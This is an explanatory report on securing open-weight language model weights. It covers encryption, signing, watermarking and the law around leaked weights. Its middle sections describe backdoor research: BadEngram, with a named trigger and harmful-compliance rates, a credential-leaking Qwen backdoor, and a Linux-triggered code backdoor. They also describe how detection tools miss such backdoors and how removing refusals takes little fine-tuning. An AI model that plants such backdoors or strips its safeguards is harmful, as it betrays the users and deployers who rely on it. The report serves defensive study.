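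Systems such as CryptoNets encrypt the user's input, not the weights. With a language model, the user encrypts a question, the server runs the model on the encrypted question, and only the user can decrypt the answer. The server has the weights in plaintext, so a customer who was sent such a system could read the weights.

The technique could still help a provider by removing a reason to ship the weights. If a bank could send encrypted prompts, the provider would never see the bank's records, and the weights would stay on the provider's servers. However, the provider would be unable to check prompts for misuse, and few customers would accept the delay if each token took 23 seconds.

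### Encrypting the weights

A provider could reverse the arrangement and send the customer encrypted weights. The customer would run the model with them, but the result would be encrypted.

In the toy version, suppose that 7,076 is an encrypted weight of 3. The customer multiplies it by an input of 4 and gets 28,304. Dividing that by 1,009 leaves a remainder of 52, whose last digit, 2, is also the last digit of the correct answer, 3 × 4 = 12. The provider must keep the number 1,009 secret from the customer, because it would also decrypt the weights, so the provider has to help decrypt every answer.

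This would give the provider unusually strong control. A copy of the encrypted weights would be useless to a thief, and the provider could end a customer's access at once by refusing to decrypt anything more, without needing expiring permissions. But a machine with no outside connection could not use the model. A language model also needs each token before it can calculate the next one, so the customer would have to contact the provider for every token or choose the tokens under encryption, which would take more computation.

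The provider would also see the answers, which a bank might not allow. The customer could hide them by adding a secret random number to each encrypted result. The provider would decrypt the sum and send it back, and the customer would subtract the random number.

That disguise creates a new way to steal the weights. The customer could send an encrypted weight instead of an encrypted answer, and the provider would decrypt it, unable to tell the difference. If the provider decrypts one score for each of 128,256 possible tokens at every step, the customer could extract a model's 8 billion weights in about 62,000 requests, or around 17 hours at one request per second. Decrypting only the chosen token would slow the theft greatly. For a firmer guarantee, the provider could demand a cryptographic proof that each result came from running the model, but producing that proof would require another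 very large calculation.

The decryption key could instead be stored in a TEE on the customer's premises. The customer would then not need to contact the provider, but security would again depend on trusted hardware, because anyone who extracted the key could decrypt all the weights.

### Program obfuscation

With program obfuscation, the customer would not need help with decryption. The provider would turn the model and its weights into a scrambled program that takes an ordinary question and returns a readable answer. The customer could run it anywhere, but could learn nothing from studying the code that they couldn't learn from the answers.

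In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this ideal for every program. Cryptographers now work mainly on a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to build it from well-studied mathematical assumptions. But the known constructions are far too slow for practical use, even on programs much smaller than a neural network.

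Even with a fast version, the customer could copy the whole scrambled program and give it to somebody else without learning the weights. The provider could make the program check for a signed permission, and nobody could remove that check from the code, but an expiry date would again depend on a clock that the computer's owner can't change. The customer could still distil the model from its answers.

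## Signed models and the detection of tampering

Encryption and weight locking are meant to stop people from copying or using a model. Tampering is a separate threat, and the recipient may need protection from it as much as the provider does. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced the guidance as a shared taxonomy of risks with evaluations and controls. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies advise enterprises to "establish provenance before behavior". An enterprise should first check a signature to confirm that it has the file the developer published, and only then test how the model responds.

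Other people may have modified or repackaged a model before an enterprise downloads it. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. According to the guidance, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Tests also cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

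BadBone, an attack on image classifiers, supports this advice. The attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, in a model that other companies will adapt to their own tasks. The backdoor works only after the victim customises the model with prompt learning, a method that takes little compute. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports that on one test the trigger worked 0.10 percent of the time before customisation, the same rate as for a clean model, and close to 99 percent of the time afterwards. Two published detection tools, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six backdoored models as clean. A company that scans a model on arrival and customises it later would be scanning before the backdoor becomes active.

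### Hashes, manifests and signatures

Signing starts with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit fingerprint for a file of any size. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter produces an unrelated hash. The only known way to find a second file with the same hash is to try about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) files.

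A hash published on a download page lets the recipient detect a damaged download, but an attacker who controls the page can replace both the file and the hash. The recipient therefore also needs to know who vouches for the hash.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced a specification for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in June 2025 (OpenSSF, 2025). The signer's software hashes every file in the model's folder. It then writes a manifest listing each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.

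The signer then signs the manifest with a private key. RSA, one widely used type of signature, works like this with toy numbers. The signer keeps the number 7 secret and publishes 33 and 3. Suppose the manifest's hash is 4:

- The signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
- The recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash.

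If an attacker alters a weight file, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also corrects the manifest, the manifest's own hash changes, perhaps to 5, and no longer matches the signature of 16. The valid signature for 5 is 14, but calculating it requires the secret number 7. Anyone could work out the secret from numbers this small, so real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits.

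OpenSSF lets signers use an ordinary key pair, a certificate they issue to themselves, or Sigstore, a free signing service. A company with its own key pair has to guard the private key for years and get the public key to every user. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account, and it records the signature in a public log.

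To verify a model, the recipient's software hashes all the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature. If the signer used Sigstore, the recipient must also state whose signature it expects. The example command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that confirms it.

This last check is necessary because an attacker can sign files too. In 2026, attackers uploaded a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal data from text, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The real model was at openai/privacy-filter, and the fake was at Open-OSS/privacy-filter with a nearly identical description. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the number. The attackers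 could have signed their files under their own identity, and the signature would have been valid, but a recipient who required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the files.

The malware in the fake repository was in the program that loaded the model. A signature on the weights alone would not have revealed it, so a manifest has to cover every file. An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and tamper with the chat template, a short piece of code that arranges a conversation before the model processes it. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes templates that silently compromise a model's output when the user types a trigger phrase.

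### Who signs

NVIDIA says it signs every model in its NIM microservices, packaged models that customers can run on their own servers. It is harder to tell whether the other large developers sign theirs. OpenSSF thanks contributors at Google, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among others, but helping to write a specification doesn't show that a company signs its own releases. Microsoft and NVIDIA tell enterprises to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk, so they presumably expect enterprises to encounter unsigned models.

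The tools are also new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025. Its developers still classed version 1.1.1, released that October, as alpha (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025).

Many people run a version of a model that somebody else has compressed to fit a smaller computer. Compression changes nearly all the stored numbers, so the signature on the original doesn't apply to the compressed file. Recipients have to either trust whoever compressed it or verify the original and compress it themselves.

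### Two backdoored Qwen models

The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers ran the model in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a programming tool, it behaved normally until the trigger appeared, then leaked the project's credentials. They wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a model backdoored this way.

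A signature check would catch this backdoor if the attacker passed the file off as Alibaba's and the recipient required Alibaba's signature. It would not help if the attacker published the model under another name, as an improved version of Qwen for programmers. Thousands of people legitimately publish modified models, and the attacker, like any of them, could sign this one.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, altered a much smaller share of a much larger model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 176 billion parameters, of which about 51 billion form a lookup table. For each short run of tokens, the model fetches an entry from the table and adds a version of it to its calculation. In simplified form:

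addition = α × W e

Here e is the entry, W is a matrix that converts it into a useful form, and α is a context-dependent gate between 0 and 1. Fogel and colleagues left the table and the main body of the model unchanged. They retrained only the six tensors that convert the entries and control the gate, which contain 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019 percent of the model. The training pushed the gate towards 0.02, almost closed, when the trigger was absent.

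The trigger was a meaningless string, ZQV-7192. The researchers tested a separately trained version of the model on each of two standard sets of harmful requests, and wrapped every request in text designed to get past refusals. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer.

| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
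| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model gave one harmful answer on HarmBench and the original gave two, so a safety test would have found nothing wrong. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the version trained on AdvBench scored 84 percent and the original scored 87, a difference that a buyer would also be unlikely to notice.

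A hash detects this change as easily as a change to the whole model. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that checks every file against a signed manifest before loading. It accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, identifying the six tensors. Checking only the lookup table would have missed the attack, which didn't touch the table. If a design distributes the memory separately from the rest of the model, the recipient therefore has to verify both parts and confirm that they belong together.

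### Models that were harmful when signed

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the files since the signer approved them. The signature is equally valid if the developer deliberately poisoned the model, or if an attacker got into the training data or the build system before signing. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't detect such a model. The program also can't detect changes made in memory after the check.

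A recipient who doubts the signer has to check the model itself for backdoors. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains a scanner for this that Microsoft described in February 2026. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious phrases and tests them as triggers. A real trigger makes the model's output much less random and makes the model focus on the trigger in isolation. Partial versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. It returns a ranked list of candidate triggers.

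The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and Microsoft doesn't claim that it finds every backdoor. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a harder case. The altered models repair security flaws correctly in normal software projects, but when the code comes from Linux, they also insert a line that prints "Hacked". The trigger is Linux's file paths and coding style rather than a secret phrase, so a scanner that searches for suspicious phrases seems poorly suited to this kind of backdoor.

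Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reports that an attacker can plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, and that AI agents based on frontier models can spot the unusual weights. This is encouraging for detecting hand-made edits, but a backdoor made by ordinary training might not stand out, because training spreads its changes over many more weights.

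Recipients can't assume that the developer has tested a model thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most followed none. Shared tests may improve this. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA released a free test suite, Model Risk Bench, in December. But a behavioural test finds a backdoor only if it includes the trigger.

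### Recipients who alter the model themselves

A signature lets recipients detect whether a model was altered before it reached them. It does not stop them from altering the model themselves, because they can skip the check and the altered model will run just as well without a valid signature.

Providers worry most about fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. BadEngram gives some idea of how small the change can be. Fogel and colleagues trained each version on 50 harmful requests, and the model then complied with roughly half to two thirds of new harmful requests when the trigger was present. A recipient who only wanted a compliant model would have an easier job, because they wouldn't need to hide anything and could alter any of the weights.

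Microsoft and NVIDIA accept that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights. They recommend that recipients filter inputs and outputs, limit access and maintain human oversight. These measures suit a bank that wants to control its own employees, but the bank can switch them off.

A provider has more control if the weights stay inside a TEE and the key broker approves only software that checks the weights against a signed manifest before loading them. If the provider also offers fine-tuning inside the TEE, it has to screen the training examples, or the recipient could use the approved service to remove the model's refusals.

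### Proving which model is running

A third party may also want to know whether a company is running the original model. If a regulator has approved a particular model for a bank's loan department, the bank could show the regulator a signed file and run a different model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique called property attestation to extend attestation from the hardware and its software to the model and what it does.

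In one system, someone sends a bank's server a question and a random challenge. The server loads the model into a confidential virtual machine, hashes it, runs it on the question and hashes the answer. The processor's trusted execution environment then produces a signed statement covering these hashes and an attestation from the GPU. A regulator can later check the statement against a reference hash from a body it trusts, without contacting the server or seeing the weights.

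The same method can attest that a company produced a compressed or fine-tuned model from a particular original. Compression breaks the link between a model and its signature, and this attestation could restore it, at least for a recipient who trusts the hardware.

A large training dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, so the software fetches records in random order from a disk that the host could tamper with. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record as the software uses it and combine the hashes in a way that ignores their order. A simplified version would add the hashes. If three records have hashes of 17, 42 and 5, the total is 64 in any order, and replacing a record would almost certainly change the total.

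The researchers built the system on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 and report an overhead of under 11 percent for common operations. They also used Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols, to check that the protocol's guarantees hold under their assumptions, which exclude side channels, devices attached to the memory bus and swapped GPUs. A bank that carried out the TEE.fail attack on its own server could therefore sign a statement naming any model.

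Each statement also covers only the operation it describes. The bank could use the approved model during the regulator's tests and another model for its customers, unless the regulator requires a statement with every answer. A provider could demand the same kind of statement from a recipient to show that it is running the unaltered model, but the recipient might have an altered copy on another machine if the plaintext weights had ever left the TEE.

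### Weights that resist fine-tuning

Signatures and attestation need a check that the recipient can't remove, whereas tamper-resistant training puts the protection in the weights, where it remains even if the recipient has them in plaintext. The developer trains the model so that later fine-tuning doesn't easily restore harmful behaviour. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps, but Qi and colleagues showed the same year that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat them. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues had more success in *Deep Ignorance* by removing texts on dangerous biology before training. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering also works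 only for knowledge that the model can do without, and a model that is good at programming needs much of what an attacker would want. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* sets out 16 unsolved problems and describes research on safety tools for open weights as limited. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* still listed fine-tuning as a way around built-in safeguards. For now, a developer can make harmful fine-tuning harder in a few subjects, but can't rely on the weights to resist a recipient with enough data and computing power.

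## The Miqu and LLaMA leaks and the tracing of copies

A recipient with plaintext weights can pass them on as well as alter them. Authorised recipients, or people working for them, leaked Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model nicknamed Miqu in 2024. A provider can't undo such a leak, but if it marked each recipient's copy, it may be able to tell whose was leaked.

### LLaMA, March 2023

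In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta released it under a noncommercial research licence and approved applicants case by case. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking applications, the model appeared on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a peer-to-peer download.

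The leaker had accidentally left a personal download link in the torrent. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posted his account online as shawwn, found the link among the partly downloaded files. The torrent would have taken him more than 16 hours, but with the link he downloaded the model from Meta's servers in about half an hour. He told others about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes later, he had put a full copy on another hosting service.

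Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and told The Verge that they matched. This showed that the model was Meta's. It also suggests that Meta had sent everybody the same weights, in which case nobody could identify the leaker from the weights. Meta could have identified the leaker from the link if it had issued a different one to each applicant, as Presser assumed, though a more careful leaker would have deleted it. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from, and it does not appear to have named anyone since.

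On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright notice against Presser's download script. GitHub applied it to all 403 repositories in the script's network of copies. This made LLaMA less convenient to download but did not affect the torrent.

### Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous account, miqudev, posted three files on Hugging Face under the title *miqu-1-70b*. They were quantised versions of one model, compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits. The files were 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, whereas 70 billion weights at 16 bits each would take up 140 gigabytes.

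Users suspected that the model came from Mistral, a French AI company, because it used Mistral's prompt format and performed unusually well. One data scientist guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", according to VentureBeat. In a 31 January post quoted by TechBriefly (2024), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. He described the leaked file as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

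Mensch did not name the customer or say whether each customer's copy had a different watermark, or whether Mistral had used the watermark to find the source. In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether quantising had removed the watermark, and another replied that Mistral had shared a quantised version with partners. The reply fits Mensch's description, but Mistral has published no test of the watermark.

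Mensch proposed an edit to the model's page, rather than demanding a takedown, and suggested in it that the poster "might consider attribution". The leaker's account accepted the edit, and the files were still on the site about a year later. By then, other users had converted the weights back to 16-bit numbers and built new models from them. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* describes one that stacks layers from Miqu and another 70-billion-parameter model.

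No comparable leak by a recipient seems to have become public by late 2026, though a recipient who quietly passed weights to one buyer might never appear in the news. Two incidents that year raised similar fears but apparently did not involve weights. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left draft documents about an unreleased model in an unsecured data store. In October, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026).

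### A different pattern for each recipient

A provider can mark a copy by changing many of its weights very slightly. It uses a secret key to generate a pattern of plus and minus signs for each recipient, then adds a small amount to the weights marked plus and subtracts it from those marked minus. The table shows four weights in recipient A's copy, each changed by 0.001.

| Original weight | A's pattern | Weight in A's copy | Change | B's pattern |
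|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | + | 0.501 | +0.001 | + |
| −0.200 | + | −0.199 | +0.001 | − |
| 0.100 | − | 0.099 | −0.001 | + |
| 0.300 | − | 0.299 | −0.001 | − |

To test a suspect copy, the provider subtracts the original weights from it and correlates the differences with each recipient's pattern, multiplying each difference by the pattern's +1 or −1 and averaging the results. A's pattern gives 0.001 in every row, so A's score is 0.001. B's pattern gives 0.001, −0.001, −0.001 and 0.001, so B's score is zero.

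Real watermarks use far more weights, so they can survive a lot of damage. Suppose the provider shifts a million weights by 0.0001 each. Later fine-tuning or compression then changes each weight by a random amount of around 0.001, ten times the size of the mark. But random changes mostly cancel out in an average over a million weights, leaving about 0.001/√1,000,000 = 0.000001. The leaker's score is still close to 0.0001, a hundred times larger. This works only if the changes are unrelated to the pattern, so recipients must not learn the pattern or get the original weights.

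### Naming one of 200 recipients

A provider with 200 recipients could give each one a separate pattern and test a leaked copy against all 200. If preparing a pattern takes a lot of work, the provider can instead number the recipients in binary and use one pattern per bit, adding the pattern for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0. Eight bits give 256 numbers, so eight patterns are enough.

An eight-bit recipient number has no spare bits for correcting errors. Recipient 77 is 01001101 in binary and recipient 76 is 01001100, so if damage to the weights flips the last bit, the provider accuses the wrong customer. Adding four check bits, for a total of twelve, lets the provider correct any single error. Correcting more errors takes more bits.

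Recipients can also combine their copies to hide the mark, which is called collusion. Suppose recipients 77 and 85 average their weights. The mark is unchanged where their bits agree, but where they differ, one copy has the pattern added and the other has it subtracted, so the two cancel.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Recipient 77 | 01001101 |
| Recipient 85 | 01010101 |
| Average of the two copies | 010??101 |

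Recipients 69, 77, 85 and 93 all match the result. Recipients 69 and 93 are innocent, but averaging their copies would have produced the same bits. If each bit is in a separate part of the model, the colluders could also combine parts of their copies to make one with 69's number.

Averaging is less effective against separate patterns. In the four-weight example, averaging A's and B's copies halves both scores to 0.0005, so both can still be identified. With ten colluders, each score falls to a tenth of its original value, and with enough colluders the scores become too small to distinguish from random damage.

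Coding theorists have also designed longer codes that resist collusion. In a Tardos code, named after the mathematician Gábor Tardos, the provider draws each recipient's symbols at random, with different odds at each position. A combined copy then almost always resembles the colluders' codes more closely than an innocent recipient's. The required code length grows with the square of the number of colluders.

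### Results for language models

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) built a watermark of this kind, called PPMoE, in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. It is for models that contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The researchers give each recipient a code of 16 positions, with four possible symbols at each. They train 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each symbol at each position. To make a recipient's copy, they add the 16 sets that match the recipient's code to the model's weights, with no further training.

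The provider can read the code in three ways. It can give the model a secret trigger phrase for each position and see which expert the router picks. It can subtract the original weights and calculate which of the 64 sets are present, much as in the correlation test. If it can only send prompts to a suspected service, it can compare the service's answers with those expected from differently marked copies.

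Liu and colleagues tested 50 marked copies of each of five models. The two methods that require access to the weights read every symbol of the code correctly. The researchers also recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 trials using only the model's answers to 128 queries per copy. The table shows the share of symbols they read correctly after an attacker altered the model.

| Alteration | From the router's choices | From the weights | From answers or probabilities |
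|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the least-used 25% of experts in the marked layers | 69–77% | 100% | At least 71% |
| Removing 50% | 33–59% | 100% | At least 71% |
| Rounding the marked weights to 4 bits | Little or no loss | 100% | At least 84% |
| 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning | At least 98% | Not reported | 100% |

The quantisation result is encouraging because people routinely compress leaked models, as they did with Miqu. The fine-tuning test is much weaker evidence because it used 600 examples in all, two per step, and a company adapting a stolen model to its own business could easily use a hundred times as many.

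The researchers also averaged the weights of marked copies. The next table gives the largest group of averaged copies in which they could identify every member in every trial.

| Code | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 64 | 50 | 20 |

A provider with 200 recipients could expect the 16-position code to expose a group of at least eight who only averaged their copies. Colluders who also pruned or retrained the averaged model might be harder to expose.

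The marked models kept 96.9 percent of the originals' accuracy on average, and Liu and colleagues call the loss of quality negligible. But a paying customer might notice some of the larger drops: one model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 67.4 to 62.7 percent, and another's score on reading comprehension fell from 45.7 to 38.3 percent.

In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) mark the embedding layer, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers. Their method needs no training and ties the marked numbers to products of the model's attention weights that stay the same if somebody reorders or rescales the weights. They also add noise elsewhere in the table so that recipients who compare copies can't easily find the marks. The researchers, who work at Lenovo, tested models with 2 to 8 billion parameters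 and report that the mark withstood fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and collusion.

The effect of merging a leaked model with another is harder to judge, because neither team lists merging among its attacks. If someone stacks whole layers, as in the model built from Miqu, a mark in the copied layers should survive, but the provider has to work out which layers were copied. Averaging the leaked model's weights with those of an unmarked relative should halve the mark's strength.

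Distillation removes a weight watermark completely, because the student has its own weights. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't afford large-scale distillation. A watermark in the model's answers could help, because Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a provider can sometimes detect traces of a statistical watermark in a model trained on watermarked text. However, the software that picks each word normally adds this kind of watermark, so a recipient with plaintext weights can leave it out. A provider that supplies the model inside a TEE could make the watermark part of the approved software.

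### Proving ownership and proving who leaked

A provider that finds a suspect model may need to prove that it owns the model, that a particular recipient leaked it, or both. A fingerprint is enough to prove ownership. It is a feature shared by every copy, such as the directions of the rows in the weight matrices, that lets the owner recognise the model even after fine-tuning. Some providers instead plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a set answer to a secret prompt.

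Fingerprints can't distinguish one recipient from another, and neither could Di Ferrante's comparison of the LLaMA files.

A recipient-specific mark can also lead to a false accusation, and the risk of a chance match increases with the number of recipients. In Guo and colleagues' method, the provider checks 50 places and counts how many fit a recipient's key unusually well. At the loosest settings they list, a place passes if its fit ranks in the best 30 percent of random results, and 30 passes count as a match. If the places are independent, an unrelated model would match a given recipient about once in 94,000 tests. When the provider tests all 200 recipients, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 in 470. Stricter settings make this far less likely, but the provider should choose them before examining the suspect copy.

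Liu and colleagues' method does not attribute a combined copy to anyone when the evidence is ambiguous. The researchers found no false matches in the answers of the unmarked versions of their five models, but five models are too few to establish how often false matches would occur.

Even a correct match identifies only the copy, not who leaked it. An outsider may have broken into the recipient's server, or an employee may have acted alone, as Mensch said of Miqu. The provider could also have leaked the file, since it can make a copy with any recipient's mark. Registering the codes with an independent party would stop the provider from inventing a code after the leak, but not from remaking a file with a registered code. Cryptographers have designed protocols that would answer this objection because the seller never sees the buyer's final marked copy. These protocols would be much harder to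 use with a model of several hundred gigabytes.

### Using a trace after a leak

The provider first has to find the leaked copy. This is easy if someone posts the files publicly, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it is feasible if someone offers the model as a public service. If a competitor uses the model only internally, the provider has nothing to test.

A reliable match lets the provider end the contract, withhold new versions and support a legal claim. It can also show which site's security failed. If a customer runs the model inside a TEE and that customer's marked weights turn up elsewhere, the provider can remove the customer's servers from the approved list and investigate how the weights leaked.

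Marking adds work to delivery because the provider can no longer send every customer the same encrypted file. Each marked copy also has different hashes, so it needs its own signed manifest. PPMoE limits the extra work by leaving the experts, which make up most of the model, identical in every copy.

Tracing deters recipients only if they know about the mark and have something to lose. A bank with a valuable contract has good reason to watch its staff, but the owner of one phone among millions may be hard to identify or not worth suing. Mistral's watermark did not deter the employee who leaked Miqu, and that employee may not have known about it. Three days after the files appeared, Mensch attributed the leak to a customer, but users had already downloaded the model and converted it to other formats.

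## Copyright, trade secrets and export rules

If a watermark shows that a particular customer leaked a model, the provider can sue that customer and may also want to sue the people who downloaded the copy. Its chances of success depend on which legal rights cover weights, which is unsettled. Four claims are available in principle, but each has a condition that weights may not meet.

| Claim | Whom it can reach | Condition most in doubt for weights |
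|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Someone who agreed to the provider's terms | Whether the defendant agreed to anything |
| Copyright | Anyone who copies the weights | Whether weights are a person's original expression |
| EU database right | Anyone who takes or reuses a substantial part | Whether training collects existing material or creates new material |
| Trade secret | Anyone who knew, or should have known, that somebody obtained the weights improperly | Whether the weights were still secret and the provider had guarded them reasonably |

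### Contracts and strangers

Breach of contract is the simplest claim against a recipient, because the provider only has to show that the recipient agreed to a term and broke it, and doesn't have to own any right in the weights. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's advice to companies that run open-weight models, notes that providers increasingly write their own licence terms for each model.

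But a contract binds only the parties to it, and the people who downloaded Miqu from Hugging Face had no agreement with Mistral. Including a licence file with the weights doesn't necessarily help. A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe a right, so nobody needs one if no one owns a right in the weights.

Lawyers who draft licences are not sure which legal right would protect model weights. According to TechTarget, the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence, updated in May 2026, grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights to cover whichever might apply.

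### Copyright

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* gives three obstacles to copyright in weights: the weights are numbers rather than program code, no programmer controls their values, and each number is purely functional.

Copyright protects compiled software, which is also a string of numbers that nobody can read, so the unreadability of weights is the weakest obstacle to protecting them. The need for a human author, which US law requires, is a more serious obstacle. A federal appeals court confirmed this requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a case about a computer-generated picture. A provider could argue that its engineers controlled the training closely enough to count as authors, but they can't predict the individual weights or explain most of them.

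Wolters Kluwer considers technical function the hardest obstacle to copyright in model weights. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that expression dictated by its technical function is not original, so copyright does not protect it. A weight of 0.5 has a specific effect in the model's calculation, and no other value would have the same effect.

Michael Dolan, who heads legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, reached the same conclusion, telling TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data at that point". Copyright does protect the program that runs the model, because it is ordinary software, but a thief can write a different program with the same architecture and load the weights into that.

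### The European database right

The EU gives a separate right to anyone who invests substantially in a database. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment in the contents can start a new term. If the right applied to weights, a provider could act against strangers who copied them and probably also against people who distributed fine-tuned versions. The right would not cover a distilled model.

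The law defines a database as a collection of independent materials that people can access individually. In an early case, the Court of Justice held that the materials must keep their value when separated. In a later one, it accepted a topographical map as a database and considered the value of the extracted information to any interested third party. Wolters Kluwer thinks the later ruling is broad enough to cover weights. The comparison seems strained, because a single weight has no value to anyone on its own, unlike a point from a map, which can still be used to locate a hill.

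The investment must also go into obtaining, checking or presenting existing material. The Court ruled in 2004, in a dispute between British horseracing's governing body and the bookmaker William Hill, that the cost of creating the material doesn't count. Training appears to create the weights, so its cost may not count. Wolters Kluwer offers two replies. The better one is that training arranges information that was already in the data, so the money went into presenting it. The other is that weights are only numbers, so they already existed and training collects them, but the same could be said of any list of numbers.

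Only people and companies based in the EU can hold this right. Mistral, which is French, could try to claim it over Miqu, but Meta could not have claimed it over LLaMA because it is a US company.

### Breaking a lock on something unprotected

Encryption might help here because both the United States and the EU ban circumventing technical protection. The US ban is in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which film studios used in 2000 to stop the magazine *2600* from posting a program that decrypted DVDs.

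The DMCA's ban on circumvention covers only measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as a film. In Lexmark v. Static Control (2004), a case about chips in printer cartridges, a US appeals court noted that the ban would not apply if the program behind the measure had no copyright. A provider whose weights have no copyright could not rely on the ban either, however strong its encryption. The EU's 2001 copyright directive also covers measures that protect material under the database right.

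A provider could try to get around this by encrypting copyrighted software in the same package as the weights, so that anyone who broke the encryption would also gain access to the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, however, recommend a loader that contains no secrets, in which case the encryption would protect only the weights.

### Meta's takedown notices

A provider can get material taken down without settling whether model weights are copyrightable, as Meta did in March 2023 when its DMCA notice led GitHub to remove a LLaMA download script and hundreds of copies of it. The copyright owner's notice must identify the work and state in good faith that the use is unauthorised, but no judge has to approve it. A platform that removes the material promptly avoids liability for it, so it has little reason to examine the copyright question first.

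If the person who posted the material sends a counter-notice, the platform must restore the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. Suing over weights could lead a court to rule that copyright doesn't protect them, which would weaken every later notice. A takedown is therefore most useful against people who don't contest it.

### Trade secrets

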